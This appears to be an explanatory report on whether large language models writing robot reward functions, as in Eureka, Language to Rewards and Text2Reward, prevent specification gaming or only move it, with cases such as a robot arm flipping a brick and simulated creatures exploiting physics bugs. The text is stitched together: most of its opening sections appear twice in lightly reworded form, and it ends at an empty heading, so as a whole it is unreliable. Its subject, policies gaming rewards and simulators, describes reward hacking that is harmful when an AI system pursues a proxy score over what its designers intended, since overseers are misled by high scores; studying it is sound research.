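# Do language models prevent specification gaming when they write robot rewards, or only move it?

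## What is specification gaming, and how does a language model write a robot's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot is doing at each moment, rather than programming its movements directly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour until the scores are high. Most of this training happens in a physics simulator, because it can take millions of attempts and real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Good reward functions are fiddly to write, and in 2023 several research groups began using large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write them.

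A reward function is only a proxy for what its author wants, so training sometimes produces behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the author intended. Researchers call this specification gaming. One view is that language models should make it rarer, because they have learned enough common sense from human text to include precautions that a busy engineer leaves out. The opposing view is that these precautions only move the problem, because closing one loophole leads the robot to exploit another in the physics, the new formula, or the score used to select the best reward.

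### Training a robot in simulation

Popov, Heess and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). At each step the learning program receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation: the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the gripper to the bricks. The policy, the rule the robot learns in training for choosing its actions, turns that state into an action, which here is nine numbers that set the speeds of the joints and fingers. A physics simulator called MuJoCo then computes what happens over the next 50 milliseconds and returns a new state. After 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, the attempt ends and the arm starts again from a random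 position.

In symbols, a policy π with adjustable parameters θ turns the state x_t into an action u_t = π(x_t; θ). The simulator supplies the next state x_{t+1} according to its dynamics p(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_t), and the reward function supplies a number r(x_t, u_t). Training searches for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · r(x_t, u_t) ],

the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Notice what is missing from this expression. It contains the reward formula r and the simulator's dynamics p, and it contains nothing about what the engineers had in mind. If either r or p is wrong, the search will climb towards the wrong thing just as diligently.

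The obvious reward for stacking is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues tried it on the full task and the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, which left the program with no reward to learn from. So they added rewards for partial progress: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it three centimetres off the table, 1.0 for the finished stack, and some smoothly varying amounts for getting closer. With the full set, the arm learned the task. Engineers call this reward shaping, and each component is a term of the reward. A penalty term subtracts from the reward for unwanted behaviour, such as high motor torque.

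Popov and colleagues warn from experience that shaping typically changes which behaviour is optimal, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely.

### A faulty reward and a faulty simulator

While designing those terms, Popov and colleagues found that their arm was flipping the brick upside down. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height, and the code used the wrong reference point to measure that height. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article that made the case famous, that the point was on the brick's underside, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped. The arm learned to flip the brick because that was far easier than gripping it, lifting it and lining it up with another brick.

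The reasoning behind the mistake was sensible. Popov and colleagues note beside their grasping term that a brick can only be three centimetres above the table if the arm is holding it. They used height as a proxy for holding, which works for almost every movement a person would think of. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Nobody would spell out these conditions to a human assistant, and it is easy to leave one out.

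The same project had two other failures. In one, the reward terms for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Each term was reasonable on its own, but combining them caused the failures.

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. A robot that exploits a bug in the simulated physics is therefore also gaming its specification, because it scores well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. A clear example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve virtual creatures. In digital evolution, a program keeps a population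 of designs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. The mechanics differ from those of reinforcement learning, but both methods search for high scores inside a simulator.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of squashy cells, to move across the ground. A simulator advances time in small steps, and smaller steps give more accurate physics but take more computation. To save computation, this simulator used larger steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the floor between steps before the program registered a collision. The program then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards. The creatures used the free energy from this push to vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

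The score was accurate here, because the creatures did travel under the simulator's physics. The simulator was the problem. Below, "simulator fault" means a difference between simulated and real physics that a policy can exploit. Cheney's team fixed this one inside the simulator, with more damping at ground contact, a minimum body size and a new rule for the time step. Reading the scoring formula alone would not have revealed the problem.

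How much specification gaming appears depends on optimiser strength, meaning how thoroughly training searches for high-reward behaviour. More training steps, larger policies and finer control all make the search more thorough. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A reward that seemed to work can therefore fail when the optimiser gets stronger, even if nobody has changed the reward.

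### The reward design problem

So far the reward has been something that a person writes, and a second person discovers to be wrong. To automate the writing, one needs a definition of a good reward that a computer can use. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, take theirs from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues. A reward design problem has four ingredients:

- a world model M = (S, A, T), meaning the possible states S, the possible actions A, and the transition function T that says which state follows from which action. In practice M is the simulator;
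- a space of reward functions, from which the designer picks one, R;
- a learning algorithm A_M, which takes a reward R and returns the policy that it finds by training on R in the world M;
- a fitness function F, which takes a finished policy and returns a single number for how good it is.

The goal is to choose a reward R that makes F(A_M(R)) as large as possible, where A_M(R) is the policy trained on R and F scores that policy. In Ma and colleagues' version, every part of the problem is code, including the reward that solves it.

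The definition separates the reward R from F, which everyday talk treats as the same thing. R is a teaching signal and can be any formula that leads to good behaviour, while F measures how well the trained policy does the task. The two need not resemble each other. For the Lego arm, a natural F would be "1 if stacked, 0 if not", which was useless as a teaching signal. The designer can use F only by submitting a trained policy and seeing the result.

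In this formulation, human intentions enter only through F. Ma and colleagues call F the ground truth, which is correct within the mathematics, but somebody wrote F too, usually in one line. For the task of making a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, F is the progress the humanoid makes from one moment to the next. F doesn't measure whether the humanoid runs in a way that a physical machine could survive.

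### How Eureka works, step by step

Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and three American universities built Eureka, the best-known system of this kind and the one with the most published detail. Ma and colleagues motivate it with a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal. Eureka automates this trial and error. It uses a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to pouring from a kettle with two robot hands.

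The loop begins with a task description, often a single sentence such as "To make the quadcopter reach and hover near a fixed position", and a piece of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the code that computes the robot's observations, so GPT-4 receives the names and types of the available variables, such as torso position, joint velocities and contact forces, but not the physics engine. Ma and colleagues left out the rest because of cost, the limit on how much text GPT-4 could take in, and a wish not to leak the simulator's internals into a prompt that should work for other simulators. Anything GPT-4 contributes about the weak points of the physics therefore has to come from its general training.

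GPT-4 receives these two texts along with standing instructions, which cast it as a reward engineer who must solve tasks "as effective as possible". The instructions require the code to return the total reward and a dictionary of its separate terms, suggest using an exponential to squeeze terms into a fixed range, and forbid any variable that the environment does not supply. They don't mention safety, energy use, motor wear, smooth movement or the limits of real hardware. If a Eureka reward penalizes, say, violent joint movements, that penalty did not come from these instructions.

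GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but Ma and colleagues found that, for every task they tried, at least one of the 16 ran in the first round. Each working candidate is used to train a separate policy from scratch with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of the robot in parallel on graphics processors. The training settings had already been tuned for the expert reward, which human researchers wrote for the same task, so any bias from these settings would favour the human-written reward.

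Next, F scores the trained policies, and the reward that produced the best one becomes the starting point for revision. Eureka gives GPT-4 a text summary of the training statistics, called the reward reflection. It lists the values of F and every reward term at intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. From the F score alone, GPT-4 could learn that a reward failed but not why. With the term-by-term record, it can see, for example, that a penalty stayed at the same value throughout, so training had no effect on it. The prompt also advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or discard a term that hardly changes, and to shrink a term that is much larger than the others.

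GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates, and the cycle repeats for five iterations. Each revision request contains only the latest winning reward and its reflection. Ma and colleagues run the procedure five times per task, each time from scratch, producing 400 candidate rewards for each task (16 × 5 × 5). They select the candidate with the highest F and train with it five more times to get the reported result. A single run of the loop took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

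GPT-4 makes plain formula errors, and the revision loop can remove them. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early draft adds the raw distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the total reward, which rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object, presumably the opposite of the intention. The revised code replaces the raw distance with an exponential that grows as the fingertip gets closer, sharpens the term for correct orientation, and adds a penalty on the object's angular velocity.

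No person watches the robot in Eureka's standard loop. A reward survives because its policy scored well on F, in that simulator, in a single training run. Errors that lower F tend to disappear over five iterations, but the loop does not select against errors that leave F unchanged or raise it. Eureka's rewards beat expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, but this result cannot by itself settle the question of gaming because it is also measured by F.

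### Fixed templates and free-form code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 much less freedom. In this Google DeepMind system, GPT-4 first turns a request such as "sit down" into a description of the motion by filling in blanks in a template, such as the height of the torso and how far a foot should lift. A second GPT-4 prompt then turns the description into calls to a small set of ready-made functions. The reward always has the form R(s, a) = −Σ_i w_i · n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i)), where each r_i measures the gap between some quantity and its target ψ_i, n_i turns the gap into a non-negative cost, and w_i is a weight. People wrote the list of gaps in advance. GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch terms off, but it cannot invent a term. Instead of training a policy, the system uses model predictive control, in which a planner continually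 recomputes the best next movements while the robot acts. The researchers prompt GPT-4 to assume that the robot can do anything, and the planner similarly found movements in simulation that were too fast and dexterous for the actual hardware. Before running the system on a real arm, the researchers wrote an extra term themselves to keep the motion slow and steady.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes free-form reward code, with if-else branches for the stages of a task, after reading a compact Python-style summary of the environment and a list of useful mathematical functions. It can also receive one worked example, a similar instruction with a verified reward, which the system retrieves from a library. An interpreter runs the code and returns any error messages for repair, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. A policy then trains on the reward, and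 a person watches a video of the result and comments in ordinary language. When the researchers asked the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to lie down, they did not specify which way up it should be, and the policy did so in a way the user did not want. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward fixed it. The person giving feedback sees the video and the learning curve but never the code, so they may miss a problem with the reward if the robot's behavior looks right.

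Eureka has a similar variant, in which a person's written comments replace the automatic reflection, but its main results come from the loop without people. In Language to Rewards people set the reward terms beforehand, in Text2Reward they judge the behaviour afterwards, and in Eureka's main loop they only supply F. All three systems used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so their results are evidence only about that model's judgement, and later models may write different code.

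### The case for prevention and the case for relocation

The argument that language models prevent specification gaming starts with why it happens. Lehman and colleagues observe that scoring functions often lack the implicit knowledge of experts. Nobody thinks to exclude the unwanted solution because it is so ridiculous. One of their examples is a lens design that met every formal requirement but contained a piece of glass over 20 metres thick. If unstated knowledge is the problem, a system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, including robotics code, looks like a decent remedy. It can easily write out routine precautions, such as keeping the torso upright, limiting the torque and avoiding jerky actions.

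Such precautions might even work against faults that nobody has identified. A penalty on rapid vibration would have lowered the scores of Cheney's soft robots even if whoever wrote it had never heard of the time-step rule. I think this is the strongest argument that language models can prevent specification gaming, because the model doesn't have to predict the bug. The unphysical trick only has to look odd in a way that ordinary good habits already discourage.

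## What is specification gaming, and how does a language model write a robot's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function instead of programming a robot's movements directly. This is a formula that scores what the robot is doing at each moment, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour until the scores are high. Most of this training happens in a physics simulator, because it can take millions of attempts and real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Writing a good reward function is fiddly, and in 2023 several research groups used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do it.

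A reward function is a proxy for what its author wanted. Training sometimes produces behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving that goal, which researchers call specification gaming. On one view, language models should make this rarer because they have learned enough common sense from human text to include precautions that a busy engineer would leave out. On the opposing view, these precautions only move the problem, because closing one loophole leads to behaviour that exploits another in the physics, the new formula, or the score used to select the final reward.

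### Training a robot in simulation

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes how a simulated robot arm at the AI company DeepMind was trained to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each step, the learning program receives the state, a list of numbers describing the situation: the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the gripper to the bricks. The policy, the rule a robot learns in training for choosing its actions, turns that state into an action, which here is nine numbers that set the speeds of the joints and fingers. The simulator, a physics program called MuJoCo, calculates what happens over the next 50 milliseconds and returns a new state. After 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, the attempt ends and the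 arm starts again from a random position.

In symbols, a policy π with adjustable parameters θ turns the state x_t into an action u_t = π(x_t; θ). The simulator supplies the next state x_{t+1} according to its dynamics p(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_t), and the reward function supplies a number r(x_t, u_t). Training searches for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · r(x_t, u_t) ],

the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This expression contains the reward formula r and the simulator's dynamics p, and it contains nothing about what the engineers had in mind. If either r or p is wrong, the search climbs towards the wrong thing all the same.

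Popov and colleagues tried the obvious reward for stacking, which is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. On the full task, the arm failed to learn, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks and so almost never earns a reward to learn from. They therefore added rewards for partial progress. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it three centimetres off the table and 1.0 for the finished stack, plus smoothly varying amounts for getting closer. With all of these rewards, the arm learned the task. Engineers call this reward shaping, and each component of the reward is called a term. A penalty term subtracts reward for unwanted behaviour, such as high motor torque.

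Popov and colleagues warn from experience that shaping typically changes which behaviour is optimal, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely.

### A faulty reward and a faulty simulator

While designing those terms, Popov and colleagues found that their arm had learned to flip the brick upside down. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height, which the code measured from the wrong reference point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article that retells the case, that the point was on the brick's underside, so flipping the brick raised that point. The arm learned to do this because it is far easier than gripping the brick, lifting it and lining it up with another brick.

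The reasoning behind the term was sensible. Popov and colleagues note beside their grasping term that a brick can be three centimetres above the table only if the arm is holding it. Height was a proxy for holding, and a good one for almost every movement a person would think of. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Nobody would bother telling a human assistant these conditions, and it is easy to leave one out.

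The same project had two other failures. In one, the reward terms for reaching and grasping produced a grip that couldn't be used for stacking. In the other, the arm grasped the brick but never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Each term was reasonable on its own, but the way they combined caused the failures.

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. A robot that scores well on its stated objective by exploiting a bug in the simulated physics, without doing what its designer intended, is therefore also gaming its specification. A clear example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who breed virtual creatures and programs. Digital evolution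 keeps a population of designs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. Its mechanics differ from those of reinforcement learning, but both search for high scores inside a simulator.

Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots, made of squashy cells, to move across the ground. A simulator advances time in small steps, and smaller steps give more accurate physics but take more computation. To save computation, this simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with so few cells, and therefore such large time steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards, which gave the creatures energy they had not generated and made them vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

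The score was accurate, since the creatures did travel under the simulated physics. The problem was in the simulator, so no one could have found it by reading only the scoring formula. In this report, a "simulator fault" is a difference between simulated and real physics that a policy can exploit. Cheney's team fixed this one inside the simulator by increasing damping at ground contact, setting a minimum body size and adding a new rule for the time step.

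How much specification gaming appears depends on optimiser strength, which is how thoroughly training searches for high-reward behaviour. More training steps, larger policies and finer control all make the search more thorough. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A reward that worked with a weak optimiser can therefore fail with a stronger one, even if nobody has changed it.

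### The reward design problem

To automate the writing of rewards, one needs a definition of a good reward that a computer can use. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, take theirs from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues. A reward design problem has four ingredients:

- a world model M = (S, A, T), meaning the possible states S, the possible actions A, and the transition function T that determines which state follows from which action. In practice M is the simulator;
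- a space of reward functions, from which the designer picks one, R;
- a learning algorithm A_M, which takes a reward R and returns the policy that it finds by training on R in the world M;
- a fitness function F, which takes a finished policy and returns a single number for how good it is.

The goal is to choose a reward R that maximizes F(A_M(R)), where A_M trains a policy on R and F scores that policy. Ma and colleagues use a version in which every part of the problem, including the chosen reward, is code.

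The definition separates the reward R, which is used to train the policy, from F, which scores the trained policy. R can be any formula that leads to good behaviour, and it need not resemble F. For the Lego arm, a natural F would be "1 if stacked, 0 if not", which was useless as a training signal. The designer can only use F by submitting a trained policy and seeing its score.

Human intentions enter this scheme almost entirely through F. Ma and colleagues call F the ground truth, which it is within the mathematics, but somebody had to write F too, usually in one line. For the task of making a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, F is the progress the humanoid makes from one moment to the next. It does not measure whether a physical robot could survive running that way.

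### How Eureka works, step by step

Eureka comes from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and three American universities. Ma and colleagues motivate it with a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal. Eureka automates the trial and error. It uses a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to pouring from a kettle with two robot hands.

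The loop begins with a task description and a piece of the simulator's source code. The description is often a single sentence, such as "To make the quadcopter reach and hover near a fixed position". A script extracts the code that computes the robot's observations, so GPT-4 receives the names and types of the available variables, such as torso position, joint velocities and contact forces, but not the physics engine. Ma and colleagues say they left out the rest to reduce cost, stay within the limit on how much text GPT-4 could take in, and avoid leaking the simulator's internals into a prompt that should work for other simulators too. The omission matters for the argument about loopholes, because anything GPT-4 contributes about weak points in the physics has to come from its general training.

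GPT-4 receives these two texts along with standing instructions, which cast it as a reward engineer who must solve tasks "as effective as possible". The instructions require the code to return the total reward and a dictionary of its separate terms, suggest using an exponential to keep terms within a fixed range, and forbid any variable that the environment does not supply. They contain nothing about safety, energy use, motor wear, smooth movement or the limits of real hardware, so any penalty in a Eureka reward for, say, violent joint movements goes beyond what they require.

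GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but Ma and colleagues found that 16 were enough to include at least one working program in the first round for every task they tried. Each working function is used to train a separate policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of the robot in parallel on graphics processors. The training settings had already been tuned for the expert reward, the function that human researchers wrote for the same task, so any bias would favour the human-written reward.

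Next, F scores the trained policies, and the reward that produced the best one becomes the starting point for revision. To guide the revision, Eureka uses what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, a text summary that lists the values of F and every reward term at intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The F score alone would show that a reward failed, but not why. The values of individual terms can show, for example, that a penalty stayed constant throughout, so training was not changing it. The prompt includes advice to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or discard a term that hardly changes, and to rescale a term that is much larger than the others.

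GPT-4 generates 16 new candidates, and the cycle runs for five iterations. Each revision request includes only the latest winning reward and its reflection. Ma and colleagues run the whole procedure five times per task, starting fresh each time, which produces 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidate rewards. The reported result comes from five new training runs using the candidate with the highest F. A single run of the loop took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

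GPT-4 can make plain formula errors when it writes a reward, and the revision loop can remove them. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early draft adds the raw distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the total reward, which rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object, presumably the opposite of the intention. The revised code replaces the raw distance with an exponential that grows as the fingertip gets closer, sharpens the term for correct orientation, and adds a penalty on the object's angular velocity.

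No person watches the robot at any point in the standard loop. A reward survives because its policy did well on the score F, in one simulator, in a single training run. An error that lowers F will tend to disappear over five iterations, but nothing in the loop works against an error that leaves F unchanged or raises it. Eureka's headline result, that its rewards beat expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, is also measured by F, so it cannot settle the question of gaming by itself.

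### Fixed templates and free-form code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives GPT-4 much less freedom. GPT-4 first turns a request such as "sit down" into a description of the motion by filling in blanks in a template, such as the height of the torso and how far a foot should lift. A second GPT-4 prompt then turns the description into calls to a small set of ready-made functions. The reward always has the form R(s, a) = −Σ_i w_i · n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i)), where each r_i measures the gap between some quantity and its target ψ_i, n_i turns the gap into a non-negative cost, and w_i is a weight. People wrote the list of gaps in advance, so GPT-4 can set the targets and switch terms off, but it cannot invent a term. Instead of training a policy, the system uses model predictive control, in which a planner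 continually recomputes the best next movements while the robot acts. The prompts instruct GPT-4 to assume that the robot can do anything, and in simulation the planner produced movements too fast and dexterous for the actual hardware. Before running the system on a real arm, the researchers had to write an extra term themselves to keep the motion slow and steady.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes free-form reward code, with if-else branches for the stages of a task, from a compact summary of the environment in the style of Python classes and a list of useful mathematical functions. The prompt can also include a similar instruction with a verified reward, retrieved from a library. An interpreter runs the code and returns any error messages for repair, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. A policy then trains on the reward, and a person watches a video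 of the result and comments in ordinary language. When the researchers asked the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to lie down, the instruction did not specify which way up it should be, and the policy lay down in a way the user did not want. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward fixed the problem. The person giving feedback sees the video and the learning curve but never the code, so they can catch behavior that looks wrong but may miss problems that aren't visible.

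Eureka has a similar variant, in which a person's written comments replace the automatic reflection, but its main results come from the loop without people. All three systems used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so their results are evidence only about that model's judgement, and later models may write different code.

### The case for prevention and the case for relocation

The case that language models prevent specification gaming starts with why it happens. Lehman and colleagues observe that scoring functions often lack experts' implicit knowledge, and so allow solutions too ridiculous for anyone to have thought of excluding. In one of their examples, an optical design met every formal requirement but contained a lens over 20 metres thick. If unstated knowledge is the problem, a system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, including code, seems like a decent remedy. It can easily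 write out routine precautions such as keeping the torso upright, limiting the torque and avoiding jerky actions.

Such precautions might even work against faults that nobody has identified. A penalty on rapid vibration would have lowered the scores of Cheney's soft robots even if its author had never heard of the time-step rule. If this argument is right, the language model doesn't need to predict the bug, because unphysical tricks tend to look odd and ordinary good habits in reward writing already discourage odd-looking movement.

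There is some reason to doubt that language models help by supplying common sense. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write a chair-pushing reward without a worked example, the code captured only some of the commonsense steps involved. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that people are good at naming the variables that matter, which takes mostly common sense, but worse at turning those variables into a working reward, which takes specialised experience. If that is right, Eureka's advantage comes from engineering the reward, since people already had the common sense.

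People who argue that language models only move specification gaming accept that generated rewards may contain sensible terms, but say a policy can still exploit those terms, as happened with the Lego arm's grasping term. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes every shaping component added to a reward as a new surface for the policy to exploit. A penalty is a formula with a threshold, a shape and a weight, and the policy can find gaps in it during training, as it can in any other part of the reward.

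Krakovna and colleagues trace simulator exploits to assumptions that designers never wrote down because they never thought of them. GPT-4 is no better placed than those designers to notice such assumptions, because Eureka's prompt leaves out the physics code. The first prompt also doesn't indicate how long training will run or how hard it will optimize the reward. Eureka then selects whichever of 16 rewards scores highest on F, so a careful reward can lose to a less careful one.

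The disagreement is about how far general good practice covers particular unknown faults. This is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between kinds of fault.

### Four places for a fault, and what would count as a fix

In the reward design problem, faults can arise in four places, two of them in the reward R. First, R may lack a term. When Yu and colleagues removed the first, descriptive stage of their system and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. Second, R may have all its terms but a bad formula or bad weights, as with the distance reward in Eureka's early draft. The third place is the simulator M, where the soft robots found their free energy. The fourth is F, which Ma and colleagues concede may not fully match what people want. The strength of the learning algorithm determines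 which of these faults come to light, though the algorithm is not itself a place for a fault in this sense.

The first two overlap. Popov and colleagues describe the Lego failure as a wrong reference point, which is a formula error. Krakovna and colleagues repair it by adding conditions about the top face and the alignment, which makes it a case of missing terms. Both descriptions are correct. The distinction is still useful because a language model could be good at remembering that a term belongs in the reward but bad at writing its formula.

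Showing that a generated reward, meaning one that a language model wrote as code, prevented gaming takes more than finding a penalty term in the code. Training without the term should produce the unwanted behaviour, and training with it should produce the intended behaviour. Somebody has to confirm the intended behaviour by a means other than the reward or F, such as watching the robot or running the policy on real hardware. The result should also hold up under longer or stronger training. A fair test of foresight also needs a failure that is not already famous, because a language model that avoids the Lego mistake may have been trained on an account of it.

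Relocation means removing a loophole in one part of the training set-up while an exploitable fault remains or appears in another. Lehman and colleagues describe a clear case from well before language models wrote rewards. Peter Krcah was evolving virtual creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall, motionless towers. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Some creatures soon scored nearly ten times better. They had evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole, and toppled head-first so that the foot of the pole swung into the air. The patch worked as designed against towers, but these new creatures were falling instead of jumping.

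Some patches do stop the gaming. Karl Sims, who bred creatures to move over land in the early 1990s, also got tall bodies that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. He let each creature settle before he started measuring, so a fall no longer earned anything. His patch and Krcah's look equally sensible on paper, and the difference only showed when the search ran again. We therefore can't tell from reward code alone whether a patch prevents gaming or only moves it.

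## Do language models add penalty terms that people leave out?

The argument that language models prevent specification gaming starts from the claim that they add precautions, such as penalty terms, that human engineers forget. Anyone can check whether those terms are present by comparing the rewards that people and models wrote for the same task, though reading the code won't establish whether a penalty works.

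The claim that language models add penalty terms people leave out needs its own evidence, because the published claims are vaguer. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says that language models can help to build "more nuanced and effective reward functions", which could mean extra penalties but could equally mean better weights. Ma and colleagues claim that a few of Eureka's rewards follow design principles that may run counter to human intuition, but they don't claim that GPT-4 included safety terms their human experts had forgotten.

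### What the published code contains

Humanoid, the task of making a simulated two-legged robot run as fast as possible, is a good place to start. The expert reward comes with NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, and Rofunc, a robot-learning library, includes a copy under NVIDIA's copyright notice. At each step the reward is

r = progress + 2 + upright + heading − c₁ Σ_j a_j² − c₂ Σ_j m_j |a_j v_j| − L.

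The first four terms reward the robot for moving towards a distant target, for not having fallen yet, for keeping its torso upright and for facing the right way. The remaining terms are penalties. The first penalizes large actions, where a_j is the command to joint j. The second approximates electricity use, where v_j is the joint's speed and m_j is the strength of its motor relative to the strongest one. L penalizes each joint that goes beyond 98% of its range. If the torso drops below a set height, a fixed "death cost" replaces the whole reward and the attempt ends.

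So the experts had already thought of effort, joint limits and falling, which covers most of what people supposedly forget.

For the same task, Ma and colleagues print two successive drafts from one Eureka run. The earlier draft rewards speed and torso height and has no penalties. The next adds a penalty on the size of the actions, which GPT-4's output describes as a way to minimise energy consumption. GPT-4 added this precaution without being asked, but the expert reward already had it, plus three others that GPT-4's version lacks.

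The same appendix has human-written and generated rewards for three tasks with a pair of simulated hands. In PushBlock the hands push two blocks to their goals, in Kettle they bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, and in CatchUnderarm they pass an object from one palm to the other. The table below leaves out terms that only measure distance from a target, since nearly every reward has those. It also has no column for collisions, because none of these rewards penalises them.

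| Task | Author of the reward | Effort or large actions | Joint limits | Falling or dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Experts | Yes, two penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid | GPT-4, earlier draft | No | No | No |
| Humanoid | GPT-4, next draft | Yes, one penalty | No | No |
| PushBlock | Experts | In the code, but not in the total | No | A setting exists, but has no effect |
| PushBlock | GPT-4 | No | No | No |
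| Kettle | Experts | No | No | No |
| Kettle | GPT-4, revising the expert reward | No | No | No |
| CatchUnderarm | Experts | No | No | No |
| CatchUnderarm | GPT-4, revising the expert reward | No | No | No |

The expert code for PushBlock is unusual because it computes a penalty on squared actions but leaves it out of the total. A comment in the code lists "action regularization" and a fall penalty as parts of the reward, and the function accepts a setting for each, but neither is added to the total. Ma and colleagues take the many commented-out lines as a sign of trial and error. Perhaps the penalty slowed learning and the researchers dropped it, or perhaps they copied the code from another task and never removed the unused parts. Either way, someone had thought of the term. GPT-4's reward for the same task has only four terms, all for closeness.

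Ma and colleagues removed unused variables from the expert code for Kettle and CatchUnderarm before giving it to GPT-4. The experts may have tried penalties for those tasks too and abandoned them, and the printed code wouldn't show it.

Across all tasks, the appendix contains nine complete rewards from Eureka runs in which no person commented on the behaviour. Six of the nine have no penalties. One of these six, the reward for FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, has three positive terms. The remaining three rewards have one penalty each. One is the Humanoid draft above, and the other two are for ShadowHand, the object-turning task described earlier. One ShadowHand penalty is meant to discourage the object from spinning too fast, though it may not work as written. The other lowers the reward when the fingertips are too far from the object. None of the nine rewards has a term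 for joint limits or collisions.

The nine rewards are a very small and skewed sample. Ma and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular points, and most had already been selected using the fitness function F. On Humanoid, any penalty that slowed the robot down would have counted against a candidate. So GPT-4 may well write penalties more often than the appendix suggests. Counting the penalties in all 400 candidates for each task would give a much better estimate, but nobody seems to have published such a count for Eureka or for newer models.

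One detail in the ShadowHand example supports the claim. GPT-4's first draft rewarded only correct orientation, and its revision added a penalty on spinning to "reinforce stable spinning behavior". The training statistics it received in between covered the orientation term, the success score and the length of the attempts, but not how fast the object was spinning. GPT-4 therefore seems to have added the penalty out of general habit rather than in response to a known fault, and the case for prevention depends on such a habit.

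### Penalties that were already in the function's inputs

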